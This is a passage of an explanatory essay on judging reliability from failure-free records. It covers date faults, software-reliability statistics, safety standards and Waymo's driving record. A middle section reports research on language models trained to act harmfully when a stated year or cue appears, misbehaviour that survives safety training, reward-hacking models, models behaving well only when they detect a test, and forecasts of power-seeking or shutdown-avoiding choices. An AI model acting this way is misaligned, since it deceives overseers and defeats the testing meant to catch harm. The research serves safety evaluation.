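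A clean record can also be evidence that a device's makers were careful, but this lowers the probability of a date fault only so far. Suppose half of all makers are careful and leave a date fault in 2% of their products, while the other half are careless and leave one in 18%. The average is 10%. If years of trouble-free use convinced the engineer that this maker was careful, the probability would fall to 2%, and further clean years would not lower it. Even skilled programmers chose the 32-bit clock, and a very long record usually means an old design, which is more likely to have that clock.

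When the date arrives, a million identical copies amount to one trial, because every copy with a correct clock and the same settings gets the same result. Using n = 1,000,000 in the formula would imply that fewer than 3 devices in a million fail at a rollover. With n = 1, the exact upper limit is a 95% failure rate, which rules out almost nothing about the next rollover date. Copies count as more than one trial only if they differ in a way that affects the result, such as their settings or how busy they are at that moment. The Cloudflare machines in 2017 differed in this way, and only some of them failed.

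### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Some reliability claims are too strong for any operating record to support, even when failures don't depend on dates. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. That target is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft might fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system just meeting the target would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in such a fleet, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

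In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost rarely allowed more than ten copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the system is this reliable, from failure-free running alone, would take about 30 billion hours.

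Their calculation assumes that the probability of failure per input is constant. If it varies with time, they write in a footnote, testers would have to put the system into the state it would have at each moment of interest and test it there. A clock-advance test does this for one date, but few testers have time to do it for every moment in a system's life.

Faster testing can make it practical to test a system that acts only rarely. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figures give an expected test time of 1.32 years instead of more than a million years. This suits equipment such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which goes unused for years and then has to work once. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

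Extrapolating from repairs does not remove the need for long testing either. The failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and one can extend the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each repair can also add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so engineers can only trust a fix after running the program for a long time again.

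Engineers also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two of them will almost never fail together. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail.

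A test can easily miss that versions fail together more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli suppose that versions fail together once in 10 million hours, when independence would predict about once in 3 billion. There would be a 92% chance of no joint failure in a hundred years of testing. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of over 300.

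Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayes's rule. Their observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the system run for a time t₀ without failing. If the observer treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the system will also get through a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. Five years without a failure therefore give an even chance of five more, and a one-in-six chance of a failure within the next year. A system would have to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting another billion. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants an even chance of a million, essentially has to start the test already believing that the system will last that long.

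A company might base such a strong belief on its development methods, which have always worked so far. But if ten projects out of ten have succeeded and nothing else is known, the same kind of reasoning, using the formula (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), gives the next project an 11-in-12 chance of success and about an 8% chance of falling short. Mathematical proof is stronger where engineers can manage it, but a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description can be wrong.

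Some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's US telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. People could learn how reliable the switches were only through long use, and even that record did not rule out the outage.

### A worst case that shrinks with use

Most software does not need to be that reliable, and a record can be very useful for supporting more modest claims. Bishop and Bloomfield showed in their 1996 paper *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* that a long record puts an upper bound on the harm hidden faults can do, even if nobody knows how rare each fault is.

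Take one fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, and suppose programmers remove it the first time it appears. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−λt), so on average it adds

λ × e^(−λt)

to the failure rate at that point. If λ is large, the fault has probably appeared already and gone. If λ is tiny, the fault is probably still there but does little harm. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 1/t, and the fault's contribution is then 1 ÷ (et). With N faults, the failure rate is at most

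N ÷ (et)

For example, if a program started with 100 faults and has run for 1,000 machine-years, it should now fail no more than 100 ÷ 2,718 times per machine-year, or about once in 27 years on each machine. The 3/n formula gives a stricter limit (once in 333 years), but it requires a record without failures. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound still holds for a program that has failed many times, as long as programmers fixed each fault.

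Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with data from real products. For a line of telephone exchanges, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times longer than the worst case. Some short times between failures after long use seemed to come from newly installed exchanges, where different settings or traffic may have triggered new faults. In another data set, the program sometimes did worse than the bound, apparently because its use kept changing. The test was also easier than a real prediction, because Bishop and Bloomfield estimated N as one and a half times the number of faults already found, while an engineer predicting at release would have to guess it.

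The bound assumes that each fault's rate stays the same, but a date fault has a rate of zero for years and then is certain to cause a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield write that when a program enters a new mode of use, the usage time is "effectively zero". Putting t = 0 into N ÷ (et) gives infinity, so there is no bound. They expect the problem to average out in the long run, once the program has been through all its modes. That works for a payroll program that does something special at the end of each month, but it doesn't cover a date that has never occurred before.

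A change in how people use a program is less drastic but can also loosen the bound. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives a toy program with a main part and two branches of ten lines each. If 99% of test runs take one branch and users later split evenly between the two, the worst-case failure rate rises by a factor of 17. If the tests had been split evenly, a later shift to one branch would not have raised it. Tests should therefore run each branch in proportion to its length, though Bishop shows that loops and shared routines make this nearly impossible in a real program. His formula divides by how often the tests ran each piece of code, so it gives no bound for code that has never run, such as the new checks in Google's Service Control before June 2025. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*,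 by Bishop and Povyakalo, addresses the same mismatch between tests and use for protection systems.

### Starting from partial beliefs

The observer with no opinion is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a system was built. Bayesian methods can use that knowledge, but the textbook version requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has one, so assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve, and the answer may depend on a choice they cannot justify.

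Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking the assessor for only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands". The method then considers every complete prior that fits this belief and reports the most pessimistic result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach for a single expert's claim in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

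The effect of admitting doubt is large. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, take a system whose makers are 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion demands. If they are wrong, they are certain that it fails no more than once in 1,000. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

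or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times worse than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Proving a still lower failure rate would hardly help. The authors mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where careful safety claims turned out to be badly wrong.

Strigini (2025) suggested to a workshop that engineers also prepare backup claims. If engineers are 90% confident that a system's failure rate is at most one in 10 million, but it could be as high as one in 100 if they are wrong, the bound on the expected failure rate is about one in 1,000. If other evidence supported a backup claim that the rate was no worse than one in 10,000 even when the main claim was wrong, the bound would improve to about one in 100,000.

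Clean use then gradually reduces the doubt. In the 2024 paper's example, assessors with 80% confidence in one failure per 100,000 demands need 1,000 clean demands before they can believe in one per 10,000. This is because, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, the most dangerous remaining possibility if the claim is wrong is a failure rate near 1 in 1,000. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one matters less. The assessors need about 8,500 clean demands to believe in one failure per 50,000, which is twice the claimed rate.

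A failure-free record does not reduce doubt about a date fault. The method assumes every demand has the same chance of failure, so an engineer with a 10% doubt about whether the software will handle 2038 correctly must account for that doubt separately and keep it at 10% until somebody tests for the fault.

More recent work deals with some of the other assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that a system will operate without failure in the future. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the method to machine learning, where the prior belief might come from how developers trained and checked the network. The arithmetic is the same, but a justified prior is harder to find.

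### Widening use step by step

A company can ask whether a system is safe enough for the next few months, rather than for good. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out a way to do this that starts with limited confidence in the system's safety, enough to justify a small trial. Each period without a mishap then extends the "confidence horizon", the amount of further use for which the risk of a mishap stays below an agreed level.

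A failure-free record supports only a limited amount of further use, and a bigger fleet reaches that limit sooner. If the record justifies running 100 machines for another year, that is enough for about five weeks with 1,000 machines. A company that expands its fleet tenfold because of one good year will soon need fresh evidence.

Suppose a system has run without a mishap for an amount of use t₀. For an observer with no prior belief, the chance that it gets through a further amount t without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). That chance is at least 90% only if the next stage is at most one-ninth as long as all use so far. About 22 stages of that maximum length would increase total use tenfold. Although each stage looks safe, the chance of getting through all of them without a mishap is only 10%.

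The answer changes if engineers have good reason to start out 90% confident that the system cannot cause a mishap at all, and claim nothing about the other 10%. After any clean period, the worst-case chance that an equally long period will also be clean is then 97%, compared with 50% for the observer with no opinion. For a period nine times as long, it is 93%, compared with 10%. Most of this confidence comes from what the engineers believed before the system ran. Bishop and colleagues find the same effect for driverless cars, where a strong prior belief cuts the clean mileage needed for one claim from 275 million miles to 69 million.

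These calculations assume that each use carries the same risk, so a confidence horizon should not extend past a known rollover date unless someone has tested the system with later dates. They also assume that the system stays the same, but many companies change their software every few weeks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry over evidence from before a change if engineers have reason to think the change did not make the system worse. That can be reasonable for a small repair, but for a rewritten system it means assuming most of what the record was supposed to show.

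### How standards credit past use

Standards bodies in civil aviation mostly do not rely on such reasoning. Regulators require the billion-hour target for the aircraft's systems but do not ask for statistical proof that the software meets it. Instead, developers are expected to follow a demanding process of design, review and testing, set out in the industry guidance now called DO-178C. According to a draft of an earlier edition, the available methods of estimating software errors did not give results that anyone could trust to the required level. Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators therefore demand a very low failure rate but accept evidence that cannot establish it.

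Under DO-178C, a company can still offer a product's service history as an alternative way of meeting some requirements. The certifying authority then looks at whether the company tracked versions and whether users reliably reported problems. It also considers how long and stable the history is, what errors occurred, how closely the old use resembles the new one, and what the company has changed since.

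IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a similar route for components that are "proven in use". The third of its four safety levels allows equipment in continuous use at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the 3/n formula, a supplier would need 30 million failure-free hours to show this with 95% confidence, or about 1,000 installations running for three and a half years. The alarm software's three million hours would have been a tenth of that. The standard also requires that the mix of inputs in the record match the mix in the new use, that the runs be independent, and that failures be reliably detected. An operating system with billions of hours in offices may therefore have very little relevant history for use in a chemical plant's shutdown system.

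British nuclear regulators ask for two separate lines of argument, one about the quality of the development and one from independent checks that include statistical testing. Guidelines from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure, which is feasible for a system that only has to shut a reactor down. Other layers of protection provide the rest of the plant's safety. Bishop and colleagues call this approach more realistic than aviation's, but they acknowledge that nuclear regulators have an easier problem because no single system has to be extremely reliable.

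Ashmore (2014) thinks standards are unlikely to require a numerical failure rate, because it cannot be calculated for every system. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that a company that could calculate the rate but only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

The conditions on past use cover changed use and new versions fairly well, since an assessor has to ask about both. Dates and long running times are easier to overlook. The Boeing 787's generator software had a clean record in the kind of use Boeing had designed it for. An assessor could have checked every condition in the aviation guidance without asking whether any aircraft had ever stayed switched on for 248 days.

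## Experiments on language models that behave differently by date or condition

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. As with other trained models, nobody can list the conditions that would change its behaviour. Some researchers have therefore deliberately trained models to hide a behaviour, to see whether the usual training would remove it or the usual tests would reveal it.

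### Behaviour hidden behind a date

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues described language models, which they called sleeper agents, that they had trained to act differently when the year stated in their input changed. The harmful behaviour was a latent fault and the stated year was its trigger. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), such behaviour could, under some conditions, survive three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce bad answers and train the model on those.

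A likely reason is that training mostly changes how a model responds to inputs like those it was trained on. If a model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, safety training without the trigger has little to correct. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of triggers that make a model switch languages. It found that the parts of the model that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language, so there was no separate part to remove.

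Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour into their models, so their result is evidence about how hard it is to remove, but not about how often, if ever, it would arise by itself.

A language model has no clock, so it gets the date from its input or infers it from its training. A tester can therefore run a clock-advance test just by typing a different year. But a trigger could also be something that implies a date, such as a news story. In 2024, Price and colleagues tested whether models can tell events after their training from earlier ones, an ability that would let a model respond to a date that nobody had stated.

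Later work has found that models connect facts with dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on facts that were true only for a certain period. On average, the models gave a fact the highest probability when the stated date fell within its period, and lower probabilities for dates further away. The best five scored 72% to 83% at telling correct statements from incorrect ones. Knowing when a past fact held is a weaker ability than recognising that an event is new, because a model can learn those dates from its training text.

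### Models with two current years

Models can get the date wrong by accident. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). For the first, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will" as the next word. They took the model's current year to be the first year for which the present and future verbs were more likely. In 13 models that had been through only their main training, this year differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average.

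The second method was to ask for the year. Two versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data ran to December 2023, at first gave scattered answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning, both consistently answered 2023.

The year a model assumes by default is therefore close to the year its training data ended, and the error grows by a year every year after that. No particular date triggers it. Tests before release take place while the error is small, so a model could pass them and then fail them two years later without having changed. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two accounts from 2025 in which mistakes of this kind made models refuse too many requests.

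Some developers deal with this by stating the date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's text. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with every year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned with a system prompt that stated the year, gave the right year 94.6% of the time. The year implied by its verbs was right only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. When the system prompt gave the year as 2223, the model answered 2223, but its verbs still implied that the present was 2023.

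The same split between the stated year and the year implied by the verbs appeared in nine models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The implied year followed the system prompt for 0.3% to 53% of the target years, even in models that always stated the year correctly. Fine-tuning on text in which every year had been shifted changed the implied year only when the new year was close to the old one. Directly editing a model's internal numbers could change either year, but an edit aimed at one left the other almost unchanged.

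This weakens the easy clock-advance test. Typing a future year changes only one of the model's two dates, so the test would probably expose behaviour tied to the stated year but could miss behaviour tied to the other date. It would probably have missed the Exchange fault of 2022 in much the same way. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not look for harmful behaviour tied to either date, so their evidence for accidental date-dependence covers only mistakes about time.

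### Conditions that nobody planned

Harmful behaviour that depends on a condition can also arise without anyone planting a trigger, though the known examples involve subjects and formats, not dates. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Developers have proposed several remedies, such as mixing the bad examples with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these remedies remove the behaviour or only hide it.

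In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a mixture of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. They then asked eight general questions unrelated to cooking, 100 times each, and got no harmful answers. By the 3/n formula, zero harmful answers in 800 would support a rate below about 0.4% for those questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing, the GPT-4o model trained with 20% poisoned recipes answered one of them harmfully 8.7% of the time.

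The researchers chose fish as the dividing line in that experiment, so a link to fish was expected. The experiment with insecure code is closer to an accident, because the good examples were ordinary conversations and nobody designed a trigger. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, so someone testing it with such questions would have seen almost nothing wrong. When the instructions asked for the answer in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25%, and it was 22% even when insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture.

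Further training on good examples reduced the rate of harmful answers. After 10,000 such examples, the rate with the code-like format was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. The evidence about this remaining effect is thin, because 0.41% is only around ten harmful answers out of 2,400. A second set of good examples gave consistent results.

Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model does not learn to do it in general. This often prevented the behaviour when the instruction was absent. However, the instruction then triggered the behaviour, as did some harmless instructions with similar wording, including ones with the opposite meaning. The results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. With one harmless instruction, some copies never showed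 the behaviour and others showed it up to 90% of the time.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that models stayed well behaved if the users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 models with that training behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were harmful when the question mentioned a class. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect.

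These experiments used small amounts of fine-tuning, whereas companies train their products on far more data, with mostly good examples. The closest evidence from a realistic setting is a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. Some models had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-style questions removed their bad behaviour in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained when they were tested on carrying out tasks. Two features of company training seem to reduce the problem. Harmful answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 trained on its own outputs, and from 18.4% to 3.1% when a DeepSeek model's training data included written reasoning.

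Dates are easier to test than these conditions because a tester can try every year from now to 2100 but can't list every subject, format and turn of phrase. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know which training data was bad is unlikely to guess the cues.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

If testers cannot list the conditions, they can still try to estimate how often a model produces a given bad output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied this in very small models, with one, two and four layers of processing. The rare event was the model choosing one particular word, or piece of a word, to come next. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or computer code, and kept events with probabilities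 between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so simple counting would usually have found no instances of the event.

Their first approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered mix in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the alteration. For example, an input that is 1,000 times as common in the altered mix as in the real one counts as one-thousandth of an event each time it appears. The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate is zero if the method finds no input that produces the output.

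Their second approach works without finding such an input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the internal numbers that determine the model's final output. It then splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 records give 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the rare output. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

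Both approaches beat simple counting, and importance sampling was the better of the two. Two years later, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods on the same models and found that their ranking depended on how the estimates were scored. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. The method that recombines records never gave zero but tended to overestimate.

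Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion chance can be split into nine successive one-in-ten chances, each easy to measure. Their estimates were closer to the truth on average, though some were far too low. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method that tends to overestimate scored better. That method may be the better choice for a safety test, since an estimate that is too low makes a system look safer than it is.

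Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers, rather than single words, from models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (internal numbers). They put 313 harmful requests to five models that had been through safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, 74% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer.

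To avoid running 10,000 tries, the researchers made a deliberately unsafe version of each model, collected its answers and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of those is 2,000 times less likely in the original. The original's rate is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. A tester would get about 100 harmful answers from 500 tries of the unsafe version, but probably none from 500 tries of the original. The estimates matched those from sampling the original directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 direct tries cannot check probabilities much below one in 10,000, so the smallest estimates were not independently confirmed. The method also uses a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and that model can be wrong.

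The newest work aims to make the sampling simpler. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model without needing an unsafe version. The model writes many answers in parallel, and they regularly shift effort towards the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out a general framework for such studies, describes the field as "still in its infancy".

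### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer also wants to know what will happen when a model answers far more questions than anybody tested. If a million queries a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there will be one a day on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such risks from a small test. It works in four steps:

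1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This can come from repeated tries or, for one fixed sentence, from the model's own word probabilities.
2. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
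4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

On this scale, a straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of three-quarters. The forecast is then 10^(−2.25), or about one in 180, for the worst query in 10,000, and 10^(−1.69), or about one in 50, for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with no harmful answer can therefore still predict harmful answers in larger samples, because it measures each query's probability of producing one, while the 3/n formula uses only the fact that none occurred.

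Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used a test of 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts for the probability of the worst choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

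With a margin of a factor of ten either way, a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean one in 100 or one in 10,000, but that may still be precise enough to decide whether a release needs more safeguards. Most of the tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, because that takes little compute, although a model can convey the same information in many other words. A smaller check that repeatedly sampled model responses gave similar patterns. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while a popular chatbot answers billions.

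### When the queries change

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same mix as the test queries. They hope past use will often be representative, and suggest building tests from it or from a small trial release. They add in a footnote that trial data does not account for changes over time.

To see why this matters, we can split the chance of a failure into two parts:

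share of queries that contain the trigger × chance of failure when the trigger is present

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 8.7% of the time when a conversation is about fishing, as in the worst case above, and never otherwise. If one conversation in 10,000 is about fishing, the overall rate is about one in 115,000, and an accurate method would report that figure. If a company that runs fishing trips then installs the model on its website, the rate there becomes about one in 11. The model has not changed, but the estimate was correct only for the earlier mix of questions.

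A date can change the first part much faster. If a company states the date in its system prompt, every conversation from 1 January 2028 will include the year 2028. A hidden behaviour tied to that year would go from almost no exposures to exposure in every conversation at once. Before then, the ten highest scores in a test would come from ordinary variation between queries, so a line through them could not be used to predict behaviour in 2028. Bayes's rule puts the same limit on clean running time before a rollover.

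Small changes in wording can greatly increase the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. They also showed that results from 30% of the reworded requests could predict the worst risk in the other 70%. But they divided the requests at random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. That makes it a fair test of predictions about similar requests, but a weak test of predictions about what people will ask next year.

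Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, a model that looks for clues about whether it is being tested and behaves well only when they indicate a test. They propose choosing a mix of inputs wide enough to give every possible later input at least a small chance, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. Whoever designs the mix still has to think of the new conditions, which is easy for dates. If each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 had an equal share, 1,000 random tests would have a 94% chance of including any given year at least once, and no special method would be needed. A cue that nobody has thought of could have such a small share that the estimate would depend entirely on the methods that gave zero or overshot in the smallest models.

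Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during use by tracking how close the worst queries come to a harmful answer. Developers would then see the risk rise as people gradually found new ways to phrase requests. But if the year triggered the harmful behavior, the scores would stay normal until the first conversations of the new year.

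## What the operating records of deployed AI systems have shown and missed

Researchers know where to look for a trigger they planted in a model, but the best evidence about triggers that nobody planted comes from AI systems already in use. Driverless cars have the best-kept records, because US rules require their operators to report crashes and some operators also publish how far their cars have driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the longest record.

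### The distance that RAND asked for

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the American death rate at about one per 100 million miles. The figure in the calculation was 1.09, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the 3/n formula, the cars would need

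3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that they matched it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. A single death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* called it "an impossible proposition" to cover such distances before releasing the cars to the public, and concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini defending the calculation. Strigini agreed that anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving has to wait a long time, and pointed out that the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

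Waymo has since covered nearly that distance, mostly by carrying passengers. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million miles for four of Waymo's five main cities at the end of 2025, and that total grew by 92 million in the next six months. So Waymo quickly drove the miles that had been out of reach before release, but did so when the public was already sharing the road with its cars.

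Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of an expected 58. At 95% confidence, three crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate as high as one in 35 million miles. That is still about one-seventh of the human rate, which is about one in 4.8 million. There were 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The reduction was largest for single-vehicle crashes (97%) and crashes at intersections (96%), and smaller for rear-end crashes (48%).

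Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but it publishes the underlying files, and other evidence agrees with them. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were almost as large when the comparison was with new cars that have modern driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, using the reports of every company that files them. That method needs no mileage data, so it cannot give a crash rate, but its results for crashes at intersections are in the same direction as Waymo's.

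Waymo's comparison with human drivers groups deaths with serious injuries, so its figure is not a direct answer to RAND's question about deaths. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped.

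An average over 271 million miles can also hide a high failure rate in a rare condition. Suppose one mile in a million crosses a flooded road. The record would contain about 271 such miles, and even if nothing went wrong on any of them, the upper limit from the 3/n formula would be about one failure every 90 flooded miles. A rate that high might matter in a storm, yet it would barely change the overall crash rate.

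### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. By that measure, they encountered many dark signals and handled most of them.

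The problem was the number of requests arriving at once. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable problems for hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

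A small increase in traffic can overwhelm a queue like this. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. At 95 a minute, nobody waits long. At 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach a person. Waymo had set up the procedure in its early days, when it had fewer cars, and wrote that it had been "effective during smaller outages". Those outages showed that the staff could answer a few cars, but not that they could keep up after the company had put hundreds more on the same streets.

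Waymo counted 829 vehicles and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest needed someone to retrieve the car. Other drivers and ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the count overstates the fault. Emergency workers moved two of the cars by hand. Waymo has since added an alarm for a sudden rise in requests from its cars, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

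### School buses, floods and closed lanes

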